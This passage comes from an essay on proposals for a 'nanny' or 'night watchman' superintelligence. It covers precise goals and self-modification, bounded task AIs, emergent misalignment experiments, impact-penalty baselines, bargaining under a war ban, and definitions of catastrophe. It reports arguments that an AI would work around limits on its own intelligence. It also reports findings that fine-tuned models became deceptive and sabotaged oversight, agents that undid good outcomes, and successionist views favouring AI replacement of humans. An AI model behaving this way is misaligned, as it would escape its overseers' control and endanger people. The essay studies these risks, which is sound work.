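Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that people would have to finish most of the work on friendly AI before they could safely switch on a nanny AI, because both have the same two requirements. The nanny's goals must be precise, because a machine that controls the world's robots can do great harm by following a slightly wrong instruction. The goals must also stay the same while the machine learns and changes, possibly for 200 years. If they are right, the nanny could not give people much extra time to work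 on friendly AI.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued about the second requirement in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Goertzel objected that the paper gave no reason why a nanny would need goals that could survive radical self-modification. He thought engineers could build a machine well beyond human intelligence without designing it to rewrite itself, and he had given his nanny inhibitions against doing so. His original essay called it "wholly implausible" that a nanny could be harder to build than an AI that stays friendly through repeated self-improvement. He thought building such an AI involved deep philosophical problems and a mind whose behaviour nobody could foresee, while the nanny was "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering job.

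Muehlhauser answered, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves, just as people do, because it helps them achieve their goals. A nanny that has to stop engineered plagues would stop more of them if it were smarter, so it has a reason to oppose the limit on its intelligence, or at least to work around it. Goertzel thought Omohundro's argument applied only to AIs that compete with one another for resources, and the nanny would have no competitors. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser said the argument doesn't require competition. He expected a superhuman AI to look for a way around any hard-wired rule that obstructed its final goals. Goertzel replied that extra power may help with a wide range of goals, but that a carefully engineered machine would not necessarily pursue it.

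Goertzel has a point. If the inhibition is one of the machine's final goals, and the machine really doesn't want to become much smarter, it has no motive to find a way around it. But somebody still has to define the inhibition correctly. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that a machine disinclined to improve itself could build a copy that lacked this disinclination. Designers can forbid copies too, but then they have to say whether a research assistant counts as a copy, or a chip factory that happens to make the machine faster. Limiting self-modification makes stable goals easier to achieve, but partly by adding another goal that designers have to define precisely.

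The limit also means that the nanny would have to stay ahead of human researchers for as long as 200 years while barely improving, and the better it polices their work, the more it must restrict. Neyman's watchman and Tegmark's Gatekeeper avoid this difficulty by continuing to improve themselves, but Goertzel's reply therefore doesn't apply to them, and their builders would need goals that survive self-improvement.

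Goertzel had less to say about the first requirement, specifying the nanny's goals precisely, which he called "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". As a partial solution, he proposed giving the nanny the goal of staying open to suggestions that it had misread its instructions, but he admitted that it might misread that goal as well. He advised people to get a feel for the nanny before giving it much power.

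His confidence also depended on the kind of machine. He thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AI with explicitly written goals, such as his own OpenCog project, into a nanny. He expected more trouble with an AI that closely copied the brain and whose designers only weakly understood its internal workings. Today's leading AI systems are not copies of brains, but their developers also have a weak understanding of how they work, because they train huge neural networks and then have to investigate what the networks have learned.

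Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the nanny had promise but were unsure whether anyone could make it work. Its goals would have to be precise enough that it would stop other AIs from taking control without itself harming human interests, and they could not tell how much easier those goals would be to define than the goals of an AI with more freedom. They also reported Goertzel and a co-author's own worry that a rapidly self-improving AI might be easier to create than a constrained nanny. This doesn't contradict Goertzel's earlier claim, because such an AI need not be friendly, but it does mean that a less careful team could finish first.

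### One short instruction

To see the problem of precision, suppose the designers tell a superintelligence to prevent rival superintelligences with as little interference as possible. Also suppose that Ada has just rented a large data centre for her new mind.

The machine first has to decide whether a researcher is building a rival. Her new system might be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at everything else. She might run ten thousand modest AIs that are harmless separately but powerful together. Or she might copy her own mind into a computer and speed it up a hundredfold, in which case stopping the rival means stopping a person. If the machine sets its threshold too high, it might miss a rival, but if it sets it too low, it will forbid medical research that could have saved lives. To choose a threshold, it has to decide how many lost cures a given reduction in danger is worth, which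 facts about computers can't settle.

Next the machine has to choose its means. It could reason with Ada, buy the data centre before she does, threaten her, damage her equipment or kill her. If it measures interference by the number of people affected, killing one person might even look like very little. The designers will want to prohibit killing, and probably also blackmail, blinding and drugging, and each prohibition adds another human value to the mandate.

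The machine must then trade intrusion against risk. Let *p* be the chance, in percentage points, that a rival appears within ten years, and let *i* be the amount of intrusion on some agreed scale. A simple machine would choose the policy with the lowest total cost:

cost = p + λi

λ (lambda) is the amount of extra risk worth accepting to avoid one unit of intrusion. Suppose that inspecting only the largest data centres leaves a risk of 1 point and involves 1 unit of intrusion, while monitoring every computer on Earth leaves a risk of 0.1 points and involves 20 units. The total penalty, which is risk plus λ times intrusion, is then 1 + λ for inspection and 0.1 + 20λ for universal monitoring. A machine that minimises this penalty will monitor every computer if λ is below about 0.047 and inspect only the largest data centres if λ is above it.

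The phrase "as little interference as possible" doesn't specify a value for λ. It could mean that safety always comes first, so the machine would monitor every computer if doing so reduced risk even slightly. It could also mean that leaving people alone comes first, in which case the machine would do nothing. Anyone who wants something in between has to choose a value, and people who disagree about privacy will choose different ones.

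Finally, the designers may leave out something that matters. Suppose they defined interference as searching people's property or restraining them, and forgot about power cuts. The machine can stop Ada's project by blacking out her whole district, including a hospital, or by cutting power to the data centre alone, which takes slightly longer and leaves the risk 0.001 points higher. Its calculation gives no weight to harm to the patients, so it would choose the blackout however many patients there were.

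This differs from being neutral about the patients. A neutral referee doesn't care which team wins, but will stop the match if a player has a heart attack. A machine that gives the player's life zero weight would let the match continue if stopping it would lose even a second of play. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the general point that indifference to human values, including survival, could be enough to make a powerful AI dangerous, even if it isn't hostile. Leaving a value out of a mandate therefore means deciding that everything in the mandate matters more.

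The designers could avoid some of this by listing what the machine may do instead of what it may not. They might allow it only to send messages, inspect registered data centres and switch off registered chips. It could not black out a district, even if nobody had thought of the hospitals there. This is an improvement, and it needs fewer values than a list of every possible harm. But a rival could be developed in an unregistered data centre, and messages from a superintelligence might be extremely manipulative. The designers would have to decide how much protection to give up and what kinds of persuasion are fair.

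### A job that ends

Yudkowsky, who popularised friendly AI, also described a less ambitious machine in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). This AI would carry out short-term goals given by its users rather than make long-range plans of its own. In his example, it can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

The limit on a small mandate lies in the goal itself. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains that under a properly bounded goal, plans can't keep getting better by using more and more effort. With such a goal, the broomstick would fill the cauldron and stop. Arbital adds that bounding the main goal isn't enough, because every process inside the machine has to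 be bounded too. If one part of the broomstick's mind tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, it might never stop.

A machine of this kind would avoid much of what makes friendly AI hard. Its users would still have the difficult task of explaining what counts as curing a disease safely, but they wouldn't need to explain everything that makes life worth living. The machine could ask them questions partway through the job. It would need only enough power for that job, so it might never have to improve itself radically. Yudkowsky and Goertzel agree that a limited machine could be easier to build safely, although Yudkowsky would mainly limit the size of the job and Goertzel would mainly limit how fast the machine can change.

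But keeping the peace is an open-ended job. A rival superintelligence could appear in any year, and a little more surveillance would nearly always reduce the risk. Even Dalrymple's formula, which stops rewarding the machine once every citizen has the minimum, doesn't completely solve this, because the machine can still seek more certainty. If it is 99.9% sure that everyone has the minimum, it can work to become 99.99% sure.

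Governments could divide the work into bounded jobs, such as having an AI inspect twelve data centres this week, report what it finds and then stop. The AI would not need to know how much privacy matters. The officials who read the report would decide that, and they would also choose next week's twelve data centres. They would be constantly tempted to use this superhuman assistant against their opponents. A bounded AI needs fewer values of its own because it leaves more to its users, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted an inspector that no government could misuse.

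### What narrow training does to current models

The 2012 debate was largely about goals that programmers would write by hand. Developers now train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust its behaviour with further training (fine-tuning). Such a model can already interpret "interference" much as people do, and would probably classify cutting off a hospital's electricity as an example. The designers could write one sentence and rely on the model's common sense to fill in the details.

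This is a good answer to the practical problem, but it weakens the case for neutrality, because the model would interpret the short mandate using a large set of values it had learned elsewhere. A model that understands what people value also may not act on it, and experiments since 2025 suggest that training a model in one narrow area can change how it acts in many others.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

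Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how far emergent misalignment extends. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 unrelated prompts, such as asking what they would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. When a user needed cash quickly, one copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

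The effect also appeared when the researchers gave the model no wrong answers to imitate. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by giving it higher scores for inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, but the misalignment still spread. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

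To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern that is normally most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and who also behave badly in other ways.

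Later experiments have found similarly large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned in medicine, finance and sport on 168 prompts from outside those areas, sampling eight answers per prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. It did worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training, but it also gave bad answers to everyday questions about getting along with people.

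The harmful training in these experiments consisted of bad behaviour, and training on good advice was harmless, so the results don't show that a watchman trained on one duty would turn evil. They suggest that developers should pay attention to what behaviour the duty trains. Neyman's watchman would mostly give open warnings, and a model might generalise well from that, but the Gatekeeper's work would involve a lot of deception. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. Nobody has run the same experiment with a Gatekeeper's duties, but a model that learned to deceive Ada for humanity's sake might also learn to deceive its overseers.

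The main test is also limited for this purpose because it doesn't count a mere wish for more power as misaligned. It counts an answer as misaligned if the model shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot, but a wish for more power is one of the first things anyone would want to detect in a watchman.

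When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at just 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still detected no problem, so developers who examine a model's internal activity may get an early warning. Repair also took surprisingly little data. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign the model that had learned to write insecure code, and a similarly small amount of correct health advice reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%.

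But the researchers knew which fault they were looking for and already had questions that revealed it. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to fix. The repair also required retraining the model, which neither Neyman's watchman nor Goertzel's nanny would readily allow. The developers would therefore need to find any such fault before putting the machine in charge.

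## The default: what non-interference is measured against

A machine that has to interfere as little as possible must compare what happens with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. An order to leave people alone is incomplete unless it specifies a baseline, and the obvious choices lead to different conclusions about what counts as interference.

### Four baselines

Suppose a country called Arden is stronger than another called Belmar, but Belmar is growing faster and will overtake it within ten years. Arden's generals planned to bomb Belmar's factories before then, but dropped the plan when a night watchman started work. Arden also owes part of its wealth to a coalfield it seized from Belmar a century ago. If the watchman is instructed to leave both countries alone, what should it do about Belmar's rise?

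- The world as it stands is the arrangement on the day the machine starts work. Arden is ahead on that day, so a machine that keeps change to a minimum would slow Belmar down.
- The world without the AI is the one in which nobody ever built it. There, Arden bombs the factories and stays ahead. By this measure the watchman has already done Belmar an enormous favour, and to cancel it out, it would have to hold Belmar back or compensate Arden.
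- The world's expected course is what would happen from today if the machine, now that it exists, took no further action. Arden has given up its plan, so Belmar overtakes it, and the watchman should stand aside.
- A world of just entitlements is one in which people have whatever they have a right to. If Belmar has a right to the coalfield, the watchman can hand it back without interfering, and guarding Arden's possession of it would be the interference.

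Most people would probably choose the expected course as the baseline here. But if Arden's bombers are already in the air, the expected course is that the factories burn, so a watchman that turns the bombers back is interfering. Neyman's watchman would turn them back, so it doesn't follow this baseline consistently. It intervenes only when events would lead to something on its list of disasters.

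A baseline of just entitlements avoids that problem, because nobody has a right to bomb factories. Nozick himself used this kind of baseline to decide what counts as coercion. David Zimmerman points out in *Coercive Wage Offers* that Nozick set it entirely by people's prior rights, and that others would want to count overall welfare too. But to use a baseline of entitlements, the watchman would need a theory of who has a right to what. Even people who agree that Belmar once owned the coalfield may disagree about whether its claim lasts a hundred years. A machine that settled such questions for everyone would face the blueprint objection again.

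### Who made the status quo?

Drafters who want to avoid that argument will be drawn to the world as it stands, because it seems neutral about who deserves what. Robert Hale, a law professor, attacked the same idea in economics in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was answering an economist who wanted governments to prevent destruction and deception, enforce contracts and leave most economic matters alone. The economist thought that a government protecting property only stopped people from using force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops people who use no force at all, which is "something quite apart from merely keeping the peace."

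Hale starts with a bag of peanuts. The law forbids a hungry person to eat it, and the owner will lift that ban for five cents. He then considers a worker with no money. No law forbids eating in general, but the law of property forbids this man to eat any of the food that actually exists. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because other people own all the land and machinery. So he works for an employer, and Hale concludes that the law has coerced him into it. Workers and customers can push back by withholding their labour and their cash. Everyone's income therefore depends on how much pressure they can apply and resist, and much of that pressure comes from the law.

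Neyman's watchman keeps the peace between countries, and a border is much like a property line. Suppose that after a drought, ten thousand unarmed farmers from Belmar walk into an empty valley in Arden and plant wheat, hurting nobody. If the watchman turns them back, it is enforcing Arden's title to the valley. If it lets them stay and forbids Arden to evict them by force, it has more or less ended that title. An instruction to keep the peace doesn't determine which it should do.

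The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about American judges in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours by five votes to four, because it violated the freedom to make contracts. Yet the Court of that period accepted many other limits on contracts, including bans on gambling and on unsafe work in mines, according to Georgetown Law's *Against Lochner* (2018). It objected to the bakers' law because the law seemed to help labour at the expense of capital. Sunstein thought the judges' mistake was to treat the common law, the rules on property and contract that earlier judges had developed, as a natural baseline. The hours that bakers worked under those rules then looked like nobody's doing, so changing them seemed partisan and leaving them alone seemed neutral. He called this status quo neutrality.

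Scholars dispute whether the judges really thought this way. David Bernstein, another legal scholar, examined Sunstein's historical claims in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. Sunstein (2003) conceded in *Reply* that his article "was not a work of legal history", although he thought Bernstein's account was incomplete. But the argument about baselines doesn't depend on what the judges believed in 1905, because people made the rules of property and drew Arden's borders either way.

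A better objection is that Hale's reasoning proves too much. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on a recent philosophy paper of the same name, applies it to the human body. The law stops a dying patient from taking a stranger's kidney, so on Hale's view a stranger who refuses to donate one is coercing the patient, which sounds absurd. Hale could accept this and say that the coercion is entirely justified, since he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. His argument then shows only that enforcing present holdings is a choice that needs a justification, which is less than some of his admirers hoped. It leaves open whether a good justification exists.

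### The case for starting from the present

One justification is that people have built their lives around things as they are. Families moved to Arden's coalfield three generations ago, and today's miners took nothing from anyone. Naiff and Goel (2023) make this point in *Low-impact agency* about machines that undo their own earlier work, observing that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions based on it.

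The present is also easier to agree on than any rival default. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people converge on because it stands out. Today's borders are already on maps, but negotiators would have to work out the borders of a perfectly just world, and the war might begin before they finished. Arden could sign a treaty that protects what it has, but it would hardly sign one that started by taking its coalfield.

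These are strong reasons, but they don't support a complete freeze, because people also expect change. Students in Belmar are training for jobs in an economy they expect to lead the world, and a watchman that held Belmar back would upset their plans just as returning the coalfield would upset the miners'. Settled expectations are a reason to protect current possessions while letting countries rise and fall peacefully, which combines the first baseline with the third.

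The starting date matters too. If Arden learns that the watchman will protect all borders from January, it has a reason to seize a second coalfield in December. The drafters could backdate the protection to before the talks became public, but then they would have to decide which earlier seizures to accept. The whole defence rests on the harm of reopening old quarrels, and avoiding that harm requires Belmar to give up its claim. Belmar might agree that the claim is worth giving up for peace without agreeing that the arrangement is neutral.

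### What robots do under each baseline

AI researchers met the same problem on a much smaller scale when they tried to stop robots from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Designers can't list everything that a robot should leave undisturbed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty instead. At each step the machine receives

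r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the agent's task, s is the state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that distance matters. The researchers tested three choices of s′ in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the best possible behaviour and 0 meant the bad behaviour each test was designed to detect.

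The starting-state baseline is the world as the machine first found it. One test was set in a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated errand. With two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt because the customer would have permanently changed the room by eating it. That agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues called this behaviour interference, and a watchman that kept Belmar poor to preserve the world as it stands would be doing the same thing.

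The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It solved the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it caused a problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the rescue, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 2 points a step and 18 steps remain, leaving the vase safe would lose the agent 36 points, and it can avoid most of that loss by putting the vase back on the belt. Agents with this baseline did so under several versions of the penalty, a behavior called offsetting. A watchman that used the world without the AI as its baseline would have a similar reason to protect Belmar's factories from Arden's bombers and then ruin them in a quieter way.

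*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the machine is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to break it afterwards. This baseline comes closest to the world's expected course, and it did well in both the sushi and vase tests. But the default at each step includes the effects of the machine's earlier actions. If the machine drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the default now includes the vase breaking.

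Designers can reduce this problem by having the machine predict the later effects of each action, but in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a case where this fails. An agent going to the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A watchman might likewise shut one of Belmar's ports to search for weapons, be penalized once, and have no reason to reopen it.

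Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If a machine is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car. The 2018 paper notes that the machine would therefore not be penalized for spilling the coffee itself. A similar problem could arise with a watchman after fifty years, when the countries that relied on it no longer had armies. An aggressor could overrun them if the watchman stopped working, so almost anything it did to them short of that could look harmless by comparison.

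Turner and colleagues also offered what may be the most neutral measure of interference so far. Their penalty is

Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

Each Q<sub>i</sub> measures how well the machine could achieve some other goal after taking action a or after doing nothing (∅). An action that makes many other goals much easier or harder has a large impact. The researchers generated these goals at random, and in one test five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. A defender of the minimal mandate could reasonably take this as evidence that a machine can learn restraint without learning anyone's values.

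However, the second term still contains the baseline, and Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something different about the world. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already well arranged. The inaction baseline assumes that the world's own processes are arranging it well, and the stepwise version assumes that those processes keep adapting to what the machine does. Arden and Belmar would disagree about all three assumptions.

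### Later attempts

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) gave an exact definition of an incentive to interfere. A machine has this incentive if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, it could score higher by departing from the baseline policy. They proved that their method removes the incentive wherever actions have predictable results. But the definition takes the baseline policy as given, and they left the choice of policy outside the scope of their work. They also held that if the default turns out badly, the machine has not caused the bad outcome, which presupposes a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it.

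In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argued that some offsetting is desirable. The machine should close the front door but not put the vase back on the belt, although both actions undo something it did. To tell them apart, it has to know which effects the task was meant to produce. They also doubted that anyone could measure impact without saying what is valuable. In their example, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it might choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

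These methods have made little progress beyond toy problems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) judged that they applied only to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because they require the machine to observe its whole environment. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a simpler penalty on language-model agents that did favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers had also defined the penalised harm in advance, which makes the problem much easier than a watchman's.

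The newest work, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), explicitly relies on the designer's values. It sets the baseline at the value the designer would expect if nobody deployed the AI. Its second reference point is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of blocks in the computer game Minecraft. The further an AI moves the value from the baseline towards this second point, the more catastrophic its performance.

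In their worked example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the unrelated world is worth 0. About 4.1 of the baseline's value comes from how good the present already is, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on to make. A machine that froze this world on its first day would lose the 3.7, which is 47% of the difference between the baseline and the unrelated world, even though it broke nothing. Preserving the status quo is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice. But all these values reflect the designer's own judgments. If Arden and Belmar designed the machine together, they would first have to agree on what the next century was worth to each of them.

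### How a ban on war changes later deals

A watchman can change the result of a negotiation without taking part in it. The first reader to reply to *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that countries now bargain knowing that war is available as a last resort. If the watchman bans war, a great deal depends on what replaces it as each side's fallback if talks fail.

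Suppose Arden and Belmar are dividing an undersea gas field worth 100 units. If they fight over it, Arden will end up with 40 and Belmar with 10, and the war will destroy the rest. The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to such problems, which is to choose the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. When they are dividing a fixed total, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left:

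Arden: 40 + (100 − 40 − 10)/2 = 65

Belmar: 10 + (100 − 40 − 10)/2 = 35

Now the watchman bans war. If the talks fail, each country can safely drill only near its own coast, which is worth 20 units to each. A deal splits the remaining 60 equally, so each gets 20 + 30 = 50. The ban alone has moved 15 units from Arden to Belmar, although the watchman has no preference about how the gas is divided.

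Arden might still welcome the ban, because real talks sometimes fail. If they fail with probability p and war follows, Arden can expect 65 − 25p. On these numbers alone, Arden would prefer the ban, which guarantees it 50, only if p is above 0.6. The example leaves out the people a war would kill. But a powerful country that is confident of getting its way peacefully has a reason to oppose the watchman, or to demand something in return.

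The drafters could try to keep the old split. Under Nash's solution, Arden's share depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks, which was 30 units before the ban. If the treaty gave Arden drilling rights worth 35 and Belmar rights worth 5, the gap would still be 30 and Arden would still get 65. The treaty would permanently give Arden what it could previously get only by threatening war. Compared with the world without the AI, this treaty treats the two sides evenly, while the simple ban leaves Arden 15 units worse off. If nobody is entitled to profit from threats of war, the simple ban only returns to Belmar what it was losing to the threat.

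For most things on Earth, the reader thought, present property rights without war would probably be a reasonable fallback. Space is harder because hardly anyone owns anything there, so the drafters would have to invent a fallback. If countries fail to agree about the asteroids or other stars, the rule might be first come, first served, which favours whoever has the best rockets. Equal shares for each country would give Singapore as much as India, while equal shares for each person would give India more than two hundred times as much as Singapore. The reader worried that the great powers would have to settle some of the hardest questions before switching the watchman on, even though the proposal was meant to postpone them.

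Neyman's rule against premature claims amounts to another fallback, in which nobody gets anything until there is an agreement. It prevents a land grab but gives the most bargaining power to whoever minds waiting least. If the agreement had to be unanimous, a country that wanted humanity to stay on Earth could get its way by refusing every offer.

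## Catastrophe: what the mandate prevents and what it leaves alone

Whatever baseline the drafters choose, they let the machine depart from it to prevent a catastrophe, so the definition of "catastrophe" determines when it may use its power. Neyman explains his version with examples such as genocide and engineered viruses, but a machine that serves for decades would face cases nobody had listed and would need a definition to decide them. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and each has opponents.

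### Extinction and successors

Human extinction looks like the safest definition of catastrophe, because people can recognise it whatever they think of the good life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compared the main definitions and found that only those based on extinction avoid evaluative words such as "desirable". But humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. Humans might also evolve into another species or move to another planet, and neither would be a disaster in itself. Greaves's refined definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

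Under this version, a watchman would oddly have nothing to prevent if conscious AIs killed every human being and went on to live long, happy lives, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have survived. Greaves accepts that replacement by such creatures need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Most drafters would presumably put the word "human" back in, but some people would object.

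Goertzel describes a dispute that his friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected between "Terrans", who think humanity's continued existence matters above all, and "Cosmists", who ask why anyone should regret our disappearance if our successors are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more loving. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), went further and argued that "we should engineer our extinction". He reasoned that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they would sacrifice comparatively little, and that engineers may soon be able to design creatures with much better lives than ours. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that humans should not resist the rise of AI successors, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. *Reframing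 AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gradually gained momentum.

A lot depends on whether the loss is "comparatively small", as Shiller claims, since many people would consider the end of their families and cultures an enormous one. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* rests on a plain preference for one's own kind. Its author wouldn't sterilise or kill family members to replace them with smarter, kinder people, and feels much the same about the species. This answer is honest but partial to humans, and a neutral default was supposed to be impartial.

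A better argument for protecting humans is that Cosmists can go on living and making their case under a mandate that does so, while Terrans may end up dead under one that permits replacement. Drafters can accept this argument without deciding that humans are superior. It supports a ban on killing people much more strongly than it supports the Gatekeeper's permanent ban on building greater minds.

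Humanity could also go extinct peacefully, for example if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last human died at 95. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on extinction into three groups, which would judge this case differently. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a peaceful ending harms nobody. A further-loss view also counts the loss of everything humanity might have become. Pro-extinctionists would welcome the outcome. A superintelligence with a mandate to prevent extinction would have to side with the further-loss view and get people to have children, which is far from leaving them alone.

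### Lost potential

Extinction is also too narrow a definition of catastrophe for most people who worry about the distant future. Greaves mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world for ever. Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe covers both, since it includes extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life "for desirable future development".

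Somebody has to decide what is desirable. One future in Conn's summary of Tegmark's book is a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. Someone who values simplicity and close communities might think this the best possible outcome, while someone who hopes that people will settle other galaxies would see it as the loss of nearly everything. Bostrom's definition might even apply to a minimal mandate, since a Gatekeeper that permanently stops technological progress could destroy a great deal of potential.

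The word "potential" causes trouble too. Greaves points out that if it means the best future that is still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has not destroyed it, because the best future could still happen. She prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. This measure counts the dictatorship as a large loss. But a watchman that used it would need to know how good every possible future is, which a short mandate was supposed to make unnecessary.

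Bostrom's concept also leaves out some horrors that almost everyone would want a watchman to stop. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He called them extremely horrible and noted that they could be terminal for persecuted groups, but a watchman limited to existential catastrophes would have to let them happen. Neyman's watchman would stop them because its list also rests on the moral belief that nobody may destroy a people, even if the species survives. Hardly anyone but the aggressors would reject that belief, so it is one of the least contested values in the mandate.

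### What survival leaves out

Bostrom once recommended that people who want to do good impartially follow a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this rule using a case where a world government acts somewhat like a night watchman. In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

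They split the effect of any action into two parts:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks taking the action, and b marks the baseline. In this example, the world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 100 to 95. The first part, the gain from greater safety, is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second part, the change in how good a surviving world would be, is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4 points, even though following Maxipok would mean choosing it.

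The same calculation can favour a watchman. If the race between great powers carried a 20% risk of extinction, removing that risk would gain 20 points, which would outweigh a 5-point loss of diversity. But the drafters have to estimate both numbers, and their estimate of the second depends on their values. A missionary who hopes the whole world will share one faith wouldn't count less diversity as a loss.

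Bostrom defends Maxipok by arguing that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. A decent civilisation might keep improving until it got close to the best possible one, in which case a 5% loss would eventually disappear. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they persuaded him. Groups with different values might also divide up space, leaving a future that was partly wonderful and partly wasted. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, replied that most lock-ins with lasting effects would leave less than 10% of the possible value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, a watchman told to prevent only existential catastrophes would still have to judge most of the world's lasting institutions.

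Drafters could instead forbid lock-in directly, as Neyman does. But people often want things locked in. Many would gladly make the abolition of slavery irreversible, and a rule against all lock-in would forbid a permanent ban on slavery as well as a permanent dictatorship. To allow the first and forbid the second, the watchman would have to judge which institutions deserve to last.

### Suffering and slow decline

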